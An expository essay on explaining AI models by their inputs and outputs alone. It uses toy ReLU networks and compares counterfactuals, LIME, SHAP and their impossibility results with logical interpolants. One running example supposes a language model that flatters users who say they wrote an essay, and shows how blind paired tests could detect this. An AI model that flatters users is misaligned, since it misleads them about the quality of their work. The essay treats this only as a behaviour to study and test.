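# Explaining an AI model's behaviour by its inputs and outputs alone

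## What an input-output explanation is

An input-output explanation accounts for an AI model's behaviour by mentioning only what goes into the model and what comes out. An example is "The bank's model approves every applicant who has a job and a good loan history." An internal explanation also mentions something in between, such as a number the model computes on the way to its answer, or a circuit, a group of connected parts that together carry out one step of the computation. Researchers disagree about whether input-output explanations are enough, partly because they disagree about what an explanation is, and partly because some confuse what an explanation mentions with the evidence for it.

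### A model as a function

A trained model is a function that gives one output for each input in some range. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) treats a neural network as a function from input features (income, age, employment status) to a class such as "credit approved". A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on two occasions, because the system around the model picks a token from those probabilities, often at random, before the model runs again on the longer text. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this distinction between the language model and the system around it.

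Between input and output there is layered arithmetic. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. A unit in one of the middle layers is a hidden unit, and it passes this sum through one further rule. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the larger of zero and its argument. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. For a hidden unit with two inputs the whole calculation is

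a = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

where w1 and w2 are the weights, b is the bias and a is the unit's activation on that input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay put, while activations change from one input to the next. The word "hidden" is a little misleading, since anyone who holds the weights can work out every activation exactly. It means only that the unit belongs to neither the input nor the output.

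A toy case makes this concrete. Two sensors give readings x1 and x2, each between 0 and 10, and an alarm sounds when a network's output y is above 1. Network 1 has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

(The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, the weights into h2 are −1 and 1, and every bias is zero.) Network 2 has three hidden units and combines them differently:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
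g2 = ReLU(x1)
g3 = ReLU(x2)
y = 2·g1 − g2 + g3

Here is what each network computes on two pairs of readings.

| Readings (x1, x2) | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | h1 = 3, h2 = 0, so y = 3 + 0 = 3 | g1 = 3, g2 = 5, g3 = 2, so y = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 |
| (2, 5) | h1 = 0, h2 = 3, so y = 0 + 3 = 3 | g1 = 0, g2 = 2, g3 = 5, so y = 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 |

The alarm sounds every time, and the two networks agree on every other pair of readings too, because both compute the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. In Network 1, at most one hidden unit is above zero, and its value is the gap between the readings. In Network 2, the readings are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and g2 equals x1 and g3 equals x2. The output is therefore 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2). This equals x1 − x2 when x1 is larger, and x2 − x1 when x2 is larger, since the ReLU term is then zero.

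Two models that give the same output on every input in a stated domain are functionally equivalent on that domain, but they may differ outside it. If a faulty sensor sent the readings (−1, 0), Network 1 would output 1 and Network 2 would output 0. Within the proper range, nobody who sees only readings and outputs can tell which network is running, and this limits what behaviour can reveal about internal structure.

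The input-output explanation "The alarm sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 1" is true of both networks, but the internal explanation "The alarm sounded because h2 reached 3" can be true only of Network 1.

### The words an explanation may use

*Vocabulary* means the non-logical terms that may appear in an explanation. Logical words such as "and", "not" and "every" are always allowed. Several authors treat the vocabulary as a choice. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose, so changing the language gives a different explanation of the same model. In *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020), the vocabulary is an explicit parameter of the method, usually the activations of some hidden layer. Kolárik and colleagues, who borrow from the same branch of logic,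 choose the input features.

The raw input-output vocabulary consists of the numbers or tokens themselves, such as sensor readings, pixel values, the words of a prompt, or the probability of a next word. These terms are enough to explain the alarm, but for a language model they would produce a very long list of token sequences, which nobody wants as an explanation. So the vocabulary must also include terms defined from inputs and outputs.

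An input-output explanation can use a concept such as "flattering reply" even though no single token means flattery. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) analyses a concept as a symbol paired with the set of objects it covers, so "red" is paired with the set of red things. "Flattering reply" can likewise be paired with a set of prompts and replies, for instance those in which the reply praises an essay more highly than a panel of human graders does. The graders need only the essay and the reply, and nothing from inside the model. Under that definition, "the model gives flattering replies to users who mention that they wrote the essay" is an input-output explanation. The definition might be a poor one, and graders might disagree about borderline cases, but these are common problems with definitions.

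A term belongs in an input-output explanation if it could never apply to one of two functionally equivalent models and not the other. "Flattering reply", as just defined, passes this test, because two models with identical outputs flatter on the same occasions. "The model has a unit that tracks praise" fails, because one model could have such a unit and the other lack it. "The model wants to please the user" passes if "wants to please" is shorthand for a pattern of replies, but fails if it refers to a state inside the model that causes the pattern. Much everyday talk about AI systems switches between these two readings.

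Every hidden unit in the alarm networks is a function of the readings, so its value can be described using only inputs. For example, h2 always equals the larger of zero and x2 − x1. But h2 is still an internal term, because a statement about it is partly about how the network computes its output. For the readings (2, 5), "the larger of zero and x2 − x1 is 3" is true whichever network is installed. "h2 is 3" adds that the network computes this number as a step towards its output, and Network 2 has no unit that does so.

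Some explanations fit neither vocabulary. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The paper attributes the gap to training, because the model learned to predict text and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. This is a good explanation, but it concerns how the model came to be, whereas the dispute over input-output explanations concerns the finished model.

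### What the author may inspect

*Access* means what someone could examine before writing an explanation. The usual terms for levels of access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run the system on them and analyse the outputs. It defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything between the two. The paper classes access to documents, source code and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

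Researchers have not settled on what black-box, grey-box and white-box access mean. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the older definitions, but allows that a black-box evaluator sometimes also sees the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The strict definitions are the most useful for questions about explanation. With black-box access a person can only choose inputs and see outputs, while with white-box access a person can read and alter the weights and internal activations.

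People inside a company can write input-output explanations of a model's behaviour, and people outside can write internal ones. Still, an evaluator who has seen only outputs will tend to write about outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

Queiroz and colleagues give the example of a network that approves an application from a 30-year-old with an income of 5000, a job and a good loan history. A possible explanation is that the applicant is employed and has a good loan history, which together guarantee approval whatever the income and age. This explanation mentions only inputs and the output, but their method for establishing it uses full white-box access to the network. The method turns every weight and every ReLU into a logical constraint, and a solver then checks that no permitted income and age could change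 the decision.

Kolárik and colleagues call this sort of result a *logical explanation* of a class. It is a sufficient condition on the input that at least one input meets, and every input that meets it is assigned that class. For the alarm, "x1 is at least 7 and x2 is at most 5" is one such condition. The proof for Network 1 uses the hidden units. Under that condition, x1 − x2 is at least 2, so h1 is at least 2, so y is at least 2, so the alarm sounds. The explanation itself doesn't mention h1. Someone with black-box access could find the same condition by trying out readings, but they would have good evidence for it rather than a proof, because readings vary continuously and no finite series of trials covers them all.

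The opposite combination, internal vocabulary with black-box access, is normal in psychology. Ku and colleagues propose using it for language models, partly because the weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that made them. They suggest inferring a model's representations and processes from its systematic errors and similarity judgments, much as psychologists infer mental representations from the errors and reaction times of human subjects. The resulting statements are hypotheses about the inside of the model, and they can be wrong. In the alarm example, a tester who found that y always equals the gap between the readings might well guess that the network has one unit for each direction of the gap, which would be right about Network 1 and wrong about Network 2.

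White-box access does not by itself provide an internal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can know a network's every weight, and compute its response to any input, without understanding how it works. For example, a printout of a billion activations describes the network's internals but explains very little.

### What the explanation is asked to explain

The remaining choice is which question the explanation should answer. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) use terms from the philosophy of science to distinguish the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, from the *explanans*, whatever does the explaining. They trace much of the confusion in research on explainable AI to papers that leave the explanandum unclear.

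An explanation of a model's behaviour can answer at least three kinds of question. The first is about a single output, such as why the alarm sounded at (5, 2). The second is about the general pattern, such as when the alarm sounds. The third is about how the network gets from the readings to y. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls answers to the first kind *local* explanations and answers to the second *global* explanations.

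The single-output question can be answered in terms of either inputs or internals. "Because the readings differed by 3" answers it, and so, for Network 1, does "because h1 was 3 and h2 was 0". The general pattern is naturally described in input-output terms, since it is a pattern of inputs and outputs. A complete answer to the "how" question has to include the intermediate steps. The choice of question can therefore settle the dispute in advance. Input-output explanations are ruled out if "explain the model" means "describe how it computes its output", while internal explanations are optional if it means "tell me which inputs lead to which outputs".

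The main disagreement is over what counts as an answer to "why did the model do that?" In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) holds that answering this question about a loan model requires an account of what the model has learned from its environment, such as whether it associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. For many stakeholders, Zednik argues, this means "looking out" at the environment rather than inside the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with a tradition in which explaining why something happened means explaining, step by step, how its parts produced it, which requires looking inside the model.

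Three views follow from this. The first is that inputs and outputs are enough, because an accurate account of which inputs lead to which outputs contains what people need to know about a model's behaviour. The second, from logic, is that an explanation should be a proved link between premise and conclusion, stated in the vocabulary they share (logicians call such a link an interpolant). The third is that a statement about inputs and outputs, even a proved one, describes what a model does, while an explanation must name the internal mechanism that makes the model do it.

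## The view that inputs and outputs are enough

A bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose giving a counterfactual explanation, such as "Your income was £30,000, and if it had been £45,000 the bank would have offered you the loan." This explanation contains only inputs and outputs, and the applicant can use it without knowing whether the model is a neural network or a set of rules.

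After an automated decision, a person might want to understand why it was made, find grounds for contesting it, or learn what to change before applying again. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, and they doubt that such an explanation would help a layperson. Even the small network in their demonstration has 941 weights, while human working memory holds about seven items.

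European law has since moved partly towards this view. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit assessment under the EU's data protection regulation. It held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court said that a company could appropriately do this by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, but not by merely handing over an algorithm. This favours counterfactuals, although a duty to say how the company used the data might require more than a counterfactual provides.

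Another argument for this view is generality. A method that only changes inputs and observes outputs works on a neural network, a decision tree, or a person in a sealed room following a rule book. Methods that read hidden units need the model's weights, which many companies keep secret, and may need reworking whenever developers adopt a new architecture. Critics usually reply that very little is true of every system with inputs and outputs, so a method that assumes nothing about the inside may not reveal much about any particular model.

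Finally, a model affects people only through its outputs. A lending model might have a hidden unit that tracks applicants' race, but the unit harms nobody if no output ever depends on it. Another model might lack any such unit and still turn down the same people because of their postcodes. On this view, someone who cares about the effects should describe the behaviour. (This assumes that the description covers the inputs the model will meet in use, which is hard to establish from outside.)

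### Beliefs and goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires does not require a claim about its internal states, even when the explanation sounds like one, as in "The chess program took the bishop because it wanted to win the queen." In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what the system's makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, one works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can often predict its next move this way.

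Dennett makes the stronger claim that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases. His paper *Real Patterns* (1991) adds that a pattern is real when a description using it is shorter than a point-by-point list of the data. So "the model wants to please the user" can be a true input-output explanation if it predicts the model's replies to untried prompts and is shorter than a list of those replies. Saying that the sensor alarm wants its sensors to agree would be pointless, because |x1 − x2| > 1 already predicts everything the alarm does.

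The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation up to some length and answers by looking them up. Its behaviour would fit the intentional stance perfectly, yet most people feel it would understand nothing. A defender can answer that the table of replies would be far too large to build, so any real system that behaves this well must be doing something cleverer. That may be right, but it treats behaviour as evidence about what happens inside the system, a weaker position than Dennett's.

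### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, and that not understanding how the model works is a smaller obstacle.

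One of her examples is a computer program that calculates factorials, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Two versions of the program can go through different steps and always return the same number, much like the two alarm networks. If a climate model uses factorials, nobody needs to know which version is running in order to understand the climate.

Another example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild individual preferences *could* lead to segregation, and it doesn't matter whether the coins are on a chessboard or in a computer. Finding out whether real cities became segregated that way requires evidence about why people move house, which studying the program more closely won't provide.

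Sullivan says the same of Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. The network shows that past records can predict these diseases. To explain why a given marker goes with a given disease, researchers need medical evidence about the marker, which the network's weights would not supply.

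This only partly supports the view that inputs and outputs are enough. Sullivan asks about understanding the disease, and she grants that opacity gets in the way of understanding how the model works. She also concedes that someone who has only a mapping from inputs to outputs, with no idea what the system is doing, seems to understand very little. In later work, she says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, together with the link to the world. An input-output explanation can often name those features, for instance by showing that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

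Critics accept her argument for a weak sense of understanding but reject it for the stronger sense, in which understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it. The debate continues. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) considers machine-learning models as phenomenological models, philosophers' term for models that fit observed regularities without describing what produces them.

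### Three methods, applied to the alarm

Three methods for describing a model by its inputs and outputs dominate the literature, and the sensor alarm is small enough to work through all three by hand. At the readings (5, 2), the output y is 3, and the alarm sounds because 3 is above 1. Each method is defined from the outputs alone, so the answers below are the same for both alarm networks.

The first method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It replaces the model with a simple one that behaves similarly near a single input, known as a local surrogate. The user samples inputs z near the real input x, runs the model f on each, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

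Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to samples closer to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For the alarm, g can be a weighted sum of the two readings. Every pair of readings close to (5, 2) has x1 larger than x2, so y there is exactly x1 − x2. If we ignore the small effect of the penalty, LIME therefore returns g = x1 − x2. This says correctly that near (5, 2) the output rises with sensor 1 and falls with sensor 2. At (2, 5), however, the surrogate gives −3, while the real output is 3 and the alarm sounds.

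Wachter and colleagues think surrogates suit laypeople badly, because the person has to know how far from the original input the approximation can be trusted. But in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the same three researchers, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, call these simplified models a useful way to teach trained professionals to predict a complex system's decisions and, above all, how it might break.

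The second method, SHAP, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee adapted it to models in 2017. The team members are now the input features, and the winnings are the output. For a set S of features, v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their real values and the others take values from a *baseline*, which is an input or a collection of inputs chosen for comparison. (With a collection, v(S) is the average output.) The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in v when j joins, over every order in which the features could join:

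φj = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ]·[ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. With two features there are only two orders to average. Taking the baseline (0, 0), the values for the alarm are

v(neither) = |0 − 0| = 0
v(sensor 1) = |5 − 0| = 5
v(sensor 2) = |0 − 2| = 2
v(both) = |5 − 2| = 3

When sensor 1 joins first, it adds 5, and sensor 2 then subtracts 2. When sensor 2 joins first, it adds 2, and sensor 1 then adds 1. So φ1 = (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and φ2 = (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. Changing the baseline has changed the result, so that sensor 1 now gets all the credit and sensor 2 gets none, even though the alarm would have been silent if sensor 2 had read 4.

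| Baseline | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors read 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both sensors read 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all readings from 0 to 10, equally likely | about −0.62 | about 0.28 |

The third method finds the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues look for a new input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

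where y′ is the output they want, d measures how far x′ is from the real input, and λ sets how much it matters to hit the target. They solve this repeatedly with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The alarm falls silent when the gap between the readings shrinks from 3 to 1. If d is the sum of the changes in the two readings, the smallest change is 2, and there are endless ways to make it, such as lowering sensor 1 to 3, raising sensor 2 to 4, or moving each by 1. If d is the straight-line distance instead, the smallest change is the last of these, which gives (4, 3). Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation) before adding the changes up. If sensor 2 typically varies twice as much as sensor 1, a change to it counts half as much, and the answer becomes "The alarm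 would have been silent if sensor 2 had read 4."

In their own experiments, the answers depended heavily on this choice. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce bias against black students. For each of five students, they asked what would have had to be different for the network to give an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two allowed values, some answers required impossible earlier grades, such as −1.6. With the weighted distance, the answers were short and sensible. The three white students needed only a different exam score, while the two black students also needed to be white.

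That exposes the network's dependence on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that the network ignores it. The white students' counterfactuals don't mention race, although the same network uses it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, and they suggest giving people several. They also note that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to see can flip a classifier's answer. Such a change is a nearest counterfactual by the usual distance measures, but it doesn't help anyone understand the answer.

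The title of their paper is slightly misleading about access to the model. The applicant never needs to see inside it, but the researchers found their counterfactuals with an optimiser that uses the model's gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Computing gradients normally requires the model's weights. Someone with black-box access could search by trial and error instead, but would need many more queries.

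### Where attributions mislead

Shapley values are popular partly because they satisfy tidy mathematical conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions cause problems. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's slope along the line from a baseline input to the real one.

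Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with an applicant's income, near that applicant's actual income. The user looks at the attribution for income and decides. Bilodeau and colleagues score such a decision rule by its sensitivity and specificity, its rates of correct answers on the two kinds of model, taking the worst case over models of each kind. They prove that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading the attributions,

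specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well, since it scores 0.5 on both measures. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the applicant and changes it far away, where some of the baseline lies, to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can then have the same attribution even if one's output rises with income and the other's falls. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes ReLU networks of reasonable size but not linear models, for which the attributions are informative.

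The alarm shows the same thing on a small scale. With the averaged baseline, sensor 1 gets a negative value and sensor 2 a positive one, but at (5, 2) raising sensor 1 raises the output and raising sensor 2 lowers it, so both signs give the wrong direction. A value of zero can mislead too, as it did for sensor 2 with the first baseline. This also matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules on who could join had no effect on patients' survival.

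A worst-case theorem might reveal little about the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time within 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the change and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which fits their local design, but every method was near chance on images.

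Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They show that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for an irrelevant feature, zero for a relevant one, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

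Suppose a model approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and it approves an applicant who has a job but no guarantor. The job alone guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant in this sense. But if every combination of the two features is equally likely in the baseline, the missing guarantor still gets a Shapley value of −1/8, while the job gets 3/8.

A defender of SHAP could say that −1/8 is not a mistake, because lacking a guarantor does lower an applicant's chances when nobody knows whether they have a job. Huang and Marques-Silva want to know what settled this particular decision, and for that purpose −1/8 is misleading. I would side with the defender on this example, since −1/8 is a correct measure of an average effect, but the zero for sensor 2 is harder to excuse. Both sensors are relevant to the alarm at (5, 2), and sensor 2 gets a zero only because its contribution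 of +2 in one order cancels its contribution of −2 in the other. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the Shapley formula counts every set of features, including sets that an explanation ought to leave out.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, as income and spending do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, training can produce equally good models, one relying mainly on income and another on spending. A faithful ranking must match the model it describes, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must rank both features. The core proof takes four lines and has been verified by a proof-checking program. The result is a problem for anyone who reads a ranking as a fact about borrowers or expects it to survive retraining. Someone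 explaining a single finished model can give up stability, because the two models do behave differently.

### What defenders can still say

These results show that one number per feature is too little to explain behaviour, but they don't show that inputs and outputs are too little. The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose also uses only inputs and outputs. They advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model on enough inputs to find out. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change to ten pixels can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, however, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

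A language model's input can be thousands of tokens long, so nobody can try every variation. "Nearest" is also a poor guide for text, since the smallest change that alters a reply may be a typing error. People usually want a rule in plain English, such as the earlier example that a model gives flattering replies to users who mention they wrote the essay. The rule can come from anywhere, including a guess by another language model, as long as it predicts replies to new prompts.

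To test the rule, someone could take fifty essays that played no part in suggesting it and submit each twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Graders who don't know which version they are reading then score the praise in each reply. If the praise is higher in 45 of the 50 pairs when the essay is presented as the user's own, the rule has predicted how the model responds to new essays. A result of 27 out of 50 would be hard to tell from chance.

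Even if the test succeeded, other rules could also explain the result. The model might be responding to any personal connection, or only to the word "my". The tester can distinguish between these with more prompts, such as "my sister wrote this" or "I found this essay in my desk", without access to the weights.

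## The view from logic: an explanation in the shared vocabulary

Fifty pairs of essays can make a rule about flattery credible, but the rule might still fail on the fifty-first. Logicians set a stricter standard. They want to prove the explanation from a description of the system, and then prove the fact that needs explaining from the explanation. In 1957 the American logician William Craig proved that whenever one statement implies another, there is a third statement that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only terms that both contain.

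### Craig's interpolation theorem

A premise *entails* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premise is true. An *interpolant* for the two is a statement that meets these conditions:

1. The premise entails it.
2. It entails the conclusion.
3. Every non-logical term in it occurs in both the premise and the conclusion.

Craig's theorem is that whenever a premise entails a conclusion in first-order logic, an interpolant exists. (First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", applied to objects and their properties and relations.)

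*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives a simple example. The premise is that there is a cat and that every cat is big and green. The conclusion is that something big is a cat or a dog. Only the premise mentions green and only the conclusion mentions dogs, so an interpolant can use only "cat" and "big". "Some cat is big" is an interpolant, and so is "There is a cat, and every cat is big."

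Propositional logic is simpler, because its smallest units, called atoms, are whole statements that are either true or false. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2026) take "p and q and r" as the premise and "if s then (p or q)" as the conclusion. The shared atoms are p and q. If we count equivalent statements as one, there are exactly four interpolants: "p and q", p, q, and "p or q". The table shows why there are no others.

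| p | q | The interpolant here |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | must be true, because the premise is true if r is |
| true | false | can be either |
| false | true | can be either |
| false | false | must be false, because the conclusion is false if s is true |

An interpolant can be true or false in each of the two middle rows, which gives four possible statements. It is "p and q" if it is false in both rows, "p or q" if it is true in both, and either p alone or q alone if it is true in only one.

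### Proving the propositional case

The proof for propositional logic is also a recipe for finding an interpolant. Take an atom that occurs only in the premise, which here means r. Write the premise out twice, once with "true" in place of r and once with "false", and join the copies with "or":

(p and q and true) or (p and q and false)

The left copy simplifies to "p and q", and the right copy is always false, so the whole statement amounts to "p and q".

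The premise entails this new statement. Whenever the premise is true, r is either true or false, so the copy that matches r's value is also true.

The new statement also entails the conclusion. Suppose the new statement is true in some situation because the copy with "true" in place of r is true. If we set r to true in that situation and change nothing else, the original premise is true, and so the conclusion is too. The conclusion doesn't contain r, so setting r can't have affected it, and it was already true before the change. The same argument works for the copy with "false".

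The new statement no longer contains r. If the premise has more atoms of its own, repeat the step for each of them, and every atom left at the end will occur in the conclusion too. That completes the proof. (If the premise and conclusion share no atoms at all, the result is simply "true" or "false", so these have to count as statements.)

Eliminating an atom is different from crossing it out. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of the premise "(p or q) and not p". Crossing out q leaves "p and not p", a contradiction, which the premise doesn't entail. Eliminating q with the recipe gives "not p", which the premise does entail.

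### What Craig was looking for

The recipe uses the conclusion only to decide which atoms to eliminate. So "p and q" is an interpolant for every conclusion that follows from "p and q and r" and doesn't mention r. Logicians call such a statement a *uniform interpolant*. For a premise and a chosen part of its vocabulary, the uniform interpolant is the strongest consequence of the premise in that vocabulary, meaning that it entails every other consequence that doesn't use the eliminated terms. It is unique up to equivalence.

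One can also start from the conclusion, replace s with "true" in one copy and "false" in another, and join the two copies with "and". This gives "p or q", the weakest of the four interpolants.

Craig originally wanted to find strongest consequences in first-order logic. According to van Benthem's *The Many Faces of Interpolation* (2007), he called this the "Consequence Problem" and settled for the interpolation theorem as the best version he could prove. The abstract of Craig's recollections, *The road to two theorems of logic* (2008), traces the theorem to work on how to axiomatise the part of a theory that uses only some of its vocabulary. The same work led him to an earlier theorem, which philosophers have used to argue about theoretical terms in science.

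He had to retreat because first-order statements don't always have a strongest consequence in a smaller vocabulary. One example is the premise that nothing is above itself, that everything has something above it, and that if one thing is above a second and the second is above a third, then the first is above the third. This premise can be true only if there are infinitely many things. If we remove the word "above", only logical words remain, including "is the same thing as". The premise still entails that there are at least two things, at least three things, and so on. A strongest consequence in the remaining words would have to entail all of these. But any first-order statement in purely logical words that is true of an infinite collection is also true of some large finite one, so no consequence of the premise in those words can entail them all.

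Interpolation still holds because it deals with one conclusion at a time. If the conclusion is that there are at least five things, then "There are at least five things" is itself an interpolant, and no statement has to cover the whole endless list. For the general case, Feferman explains in *Harmonious Logic* that Craig relied on the existence of *direct* proofs, which use nothing from outside the premise and conclusion. In such a proof, one would expect terms that occur only in the premise to disappear somewhere in the middle.

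First-order logic as a whole therefore has interpolants but lacks uniform ones, while propositional logic has both. The mathematician Andrew Pitts found that uniform interpolants also exist in intuitionistic propositional logic, a weaker logic in which "p or not p" is not a general law. Van Gool calls this result surprising in *Uniform Interpolation* (2025). A logic that has interpolants must also have uniform ones if any finite set of atoms yields only finitely many statements, counting equivalent statements as one. Intuitionistic propositional logic doesn't meet that condition.

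### Defining the hidden units

Before eliminating a term, it helps to know whether the other terms already settle how it applies. A theory *implicitly defines* a term by certain others if, once those others are fixed, the theory leaves only one way to apply the term. It *explicitly defines* the term if it entails a definition that uses only those others. If a theory explicitly defines a term, it also implicitly defines it. In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that the reverse is also true in first-order logic.

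An example from Koopmann and colleagues translates easily into rules for a bank:

- The bank approves an applicant only if the applicant has a job and a good loan history.
- The bank approves anyone who has a job and a credit file.
- Anyone with a good loan history has a credit file.

No single rule defines approval in terms of job and loan history, but together the rules determine the decision for every applicant. Someone with a job and a good loan history also has a credit file, so the bank approves them. The bank rejects anyone who lacks one or the other. Approval is therefore implicitly definable, and the explicit definition is "The bank approves an applicant if and only if the applicant has a job and a good loan history."

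Craig's theorem shows why such a definition must exist. Suppose we make a second copy of the rules, with "approved*" in place of "approved" and "credit file*" in place of "credit file". Since job and loan history settle approval, any applicant who fits both sets of rules and is approved is also approved*. So the original rules, together with "approved", entail "if the starred rules hold, then approved*". The two sides share only the terms "job" and "good loan history", so there is an interpolant in those terms. Under the original rules, everyone who is approved fits the interpolant, and under the starred rules, everyone who fits it is approved*. The two sets of rules differ only in the stars, so under the original rules everyone who fits the interpolant is also approved, which makes it the definition.

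Hidden units are an easy case. In Network 1, the first of the two alarm networks, the equations h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) are already explicit definitions of the hidden units in terms of the readings. In a deeper network, each unit in the second layer has an equation that mentions units in the first. Replacing those units with their own definitions leaves only inputs. For example, if a second layer had a unit k = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), its definition would be

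k = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x2 − x1))

The same substitution works for every layer, although the formulas can become enormous.

All this assumes that the weights are known. Suppose someone knows only that a network has two hidden ReLU units and that its output is the gap between the readings. Network 1 fits that description, and so does a copy with its hidden units swapped, so that h2 is ReLU(x1 − x2). At the readings (2, 5) both networks output 3, but h2 is 3 in the original and 0 in the copy. The readings and the output therefore don't define h2 unless the weights are part of the theory. Finding two interpretations that differ on one term and agree on everything else shows that the term is not definable from the rest, a method that goes back to Alessandro Padoa in 1901.

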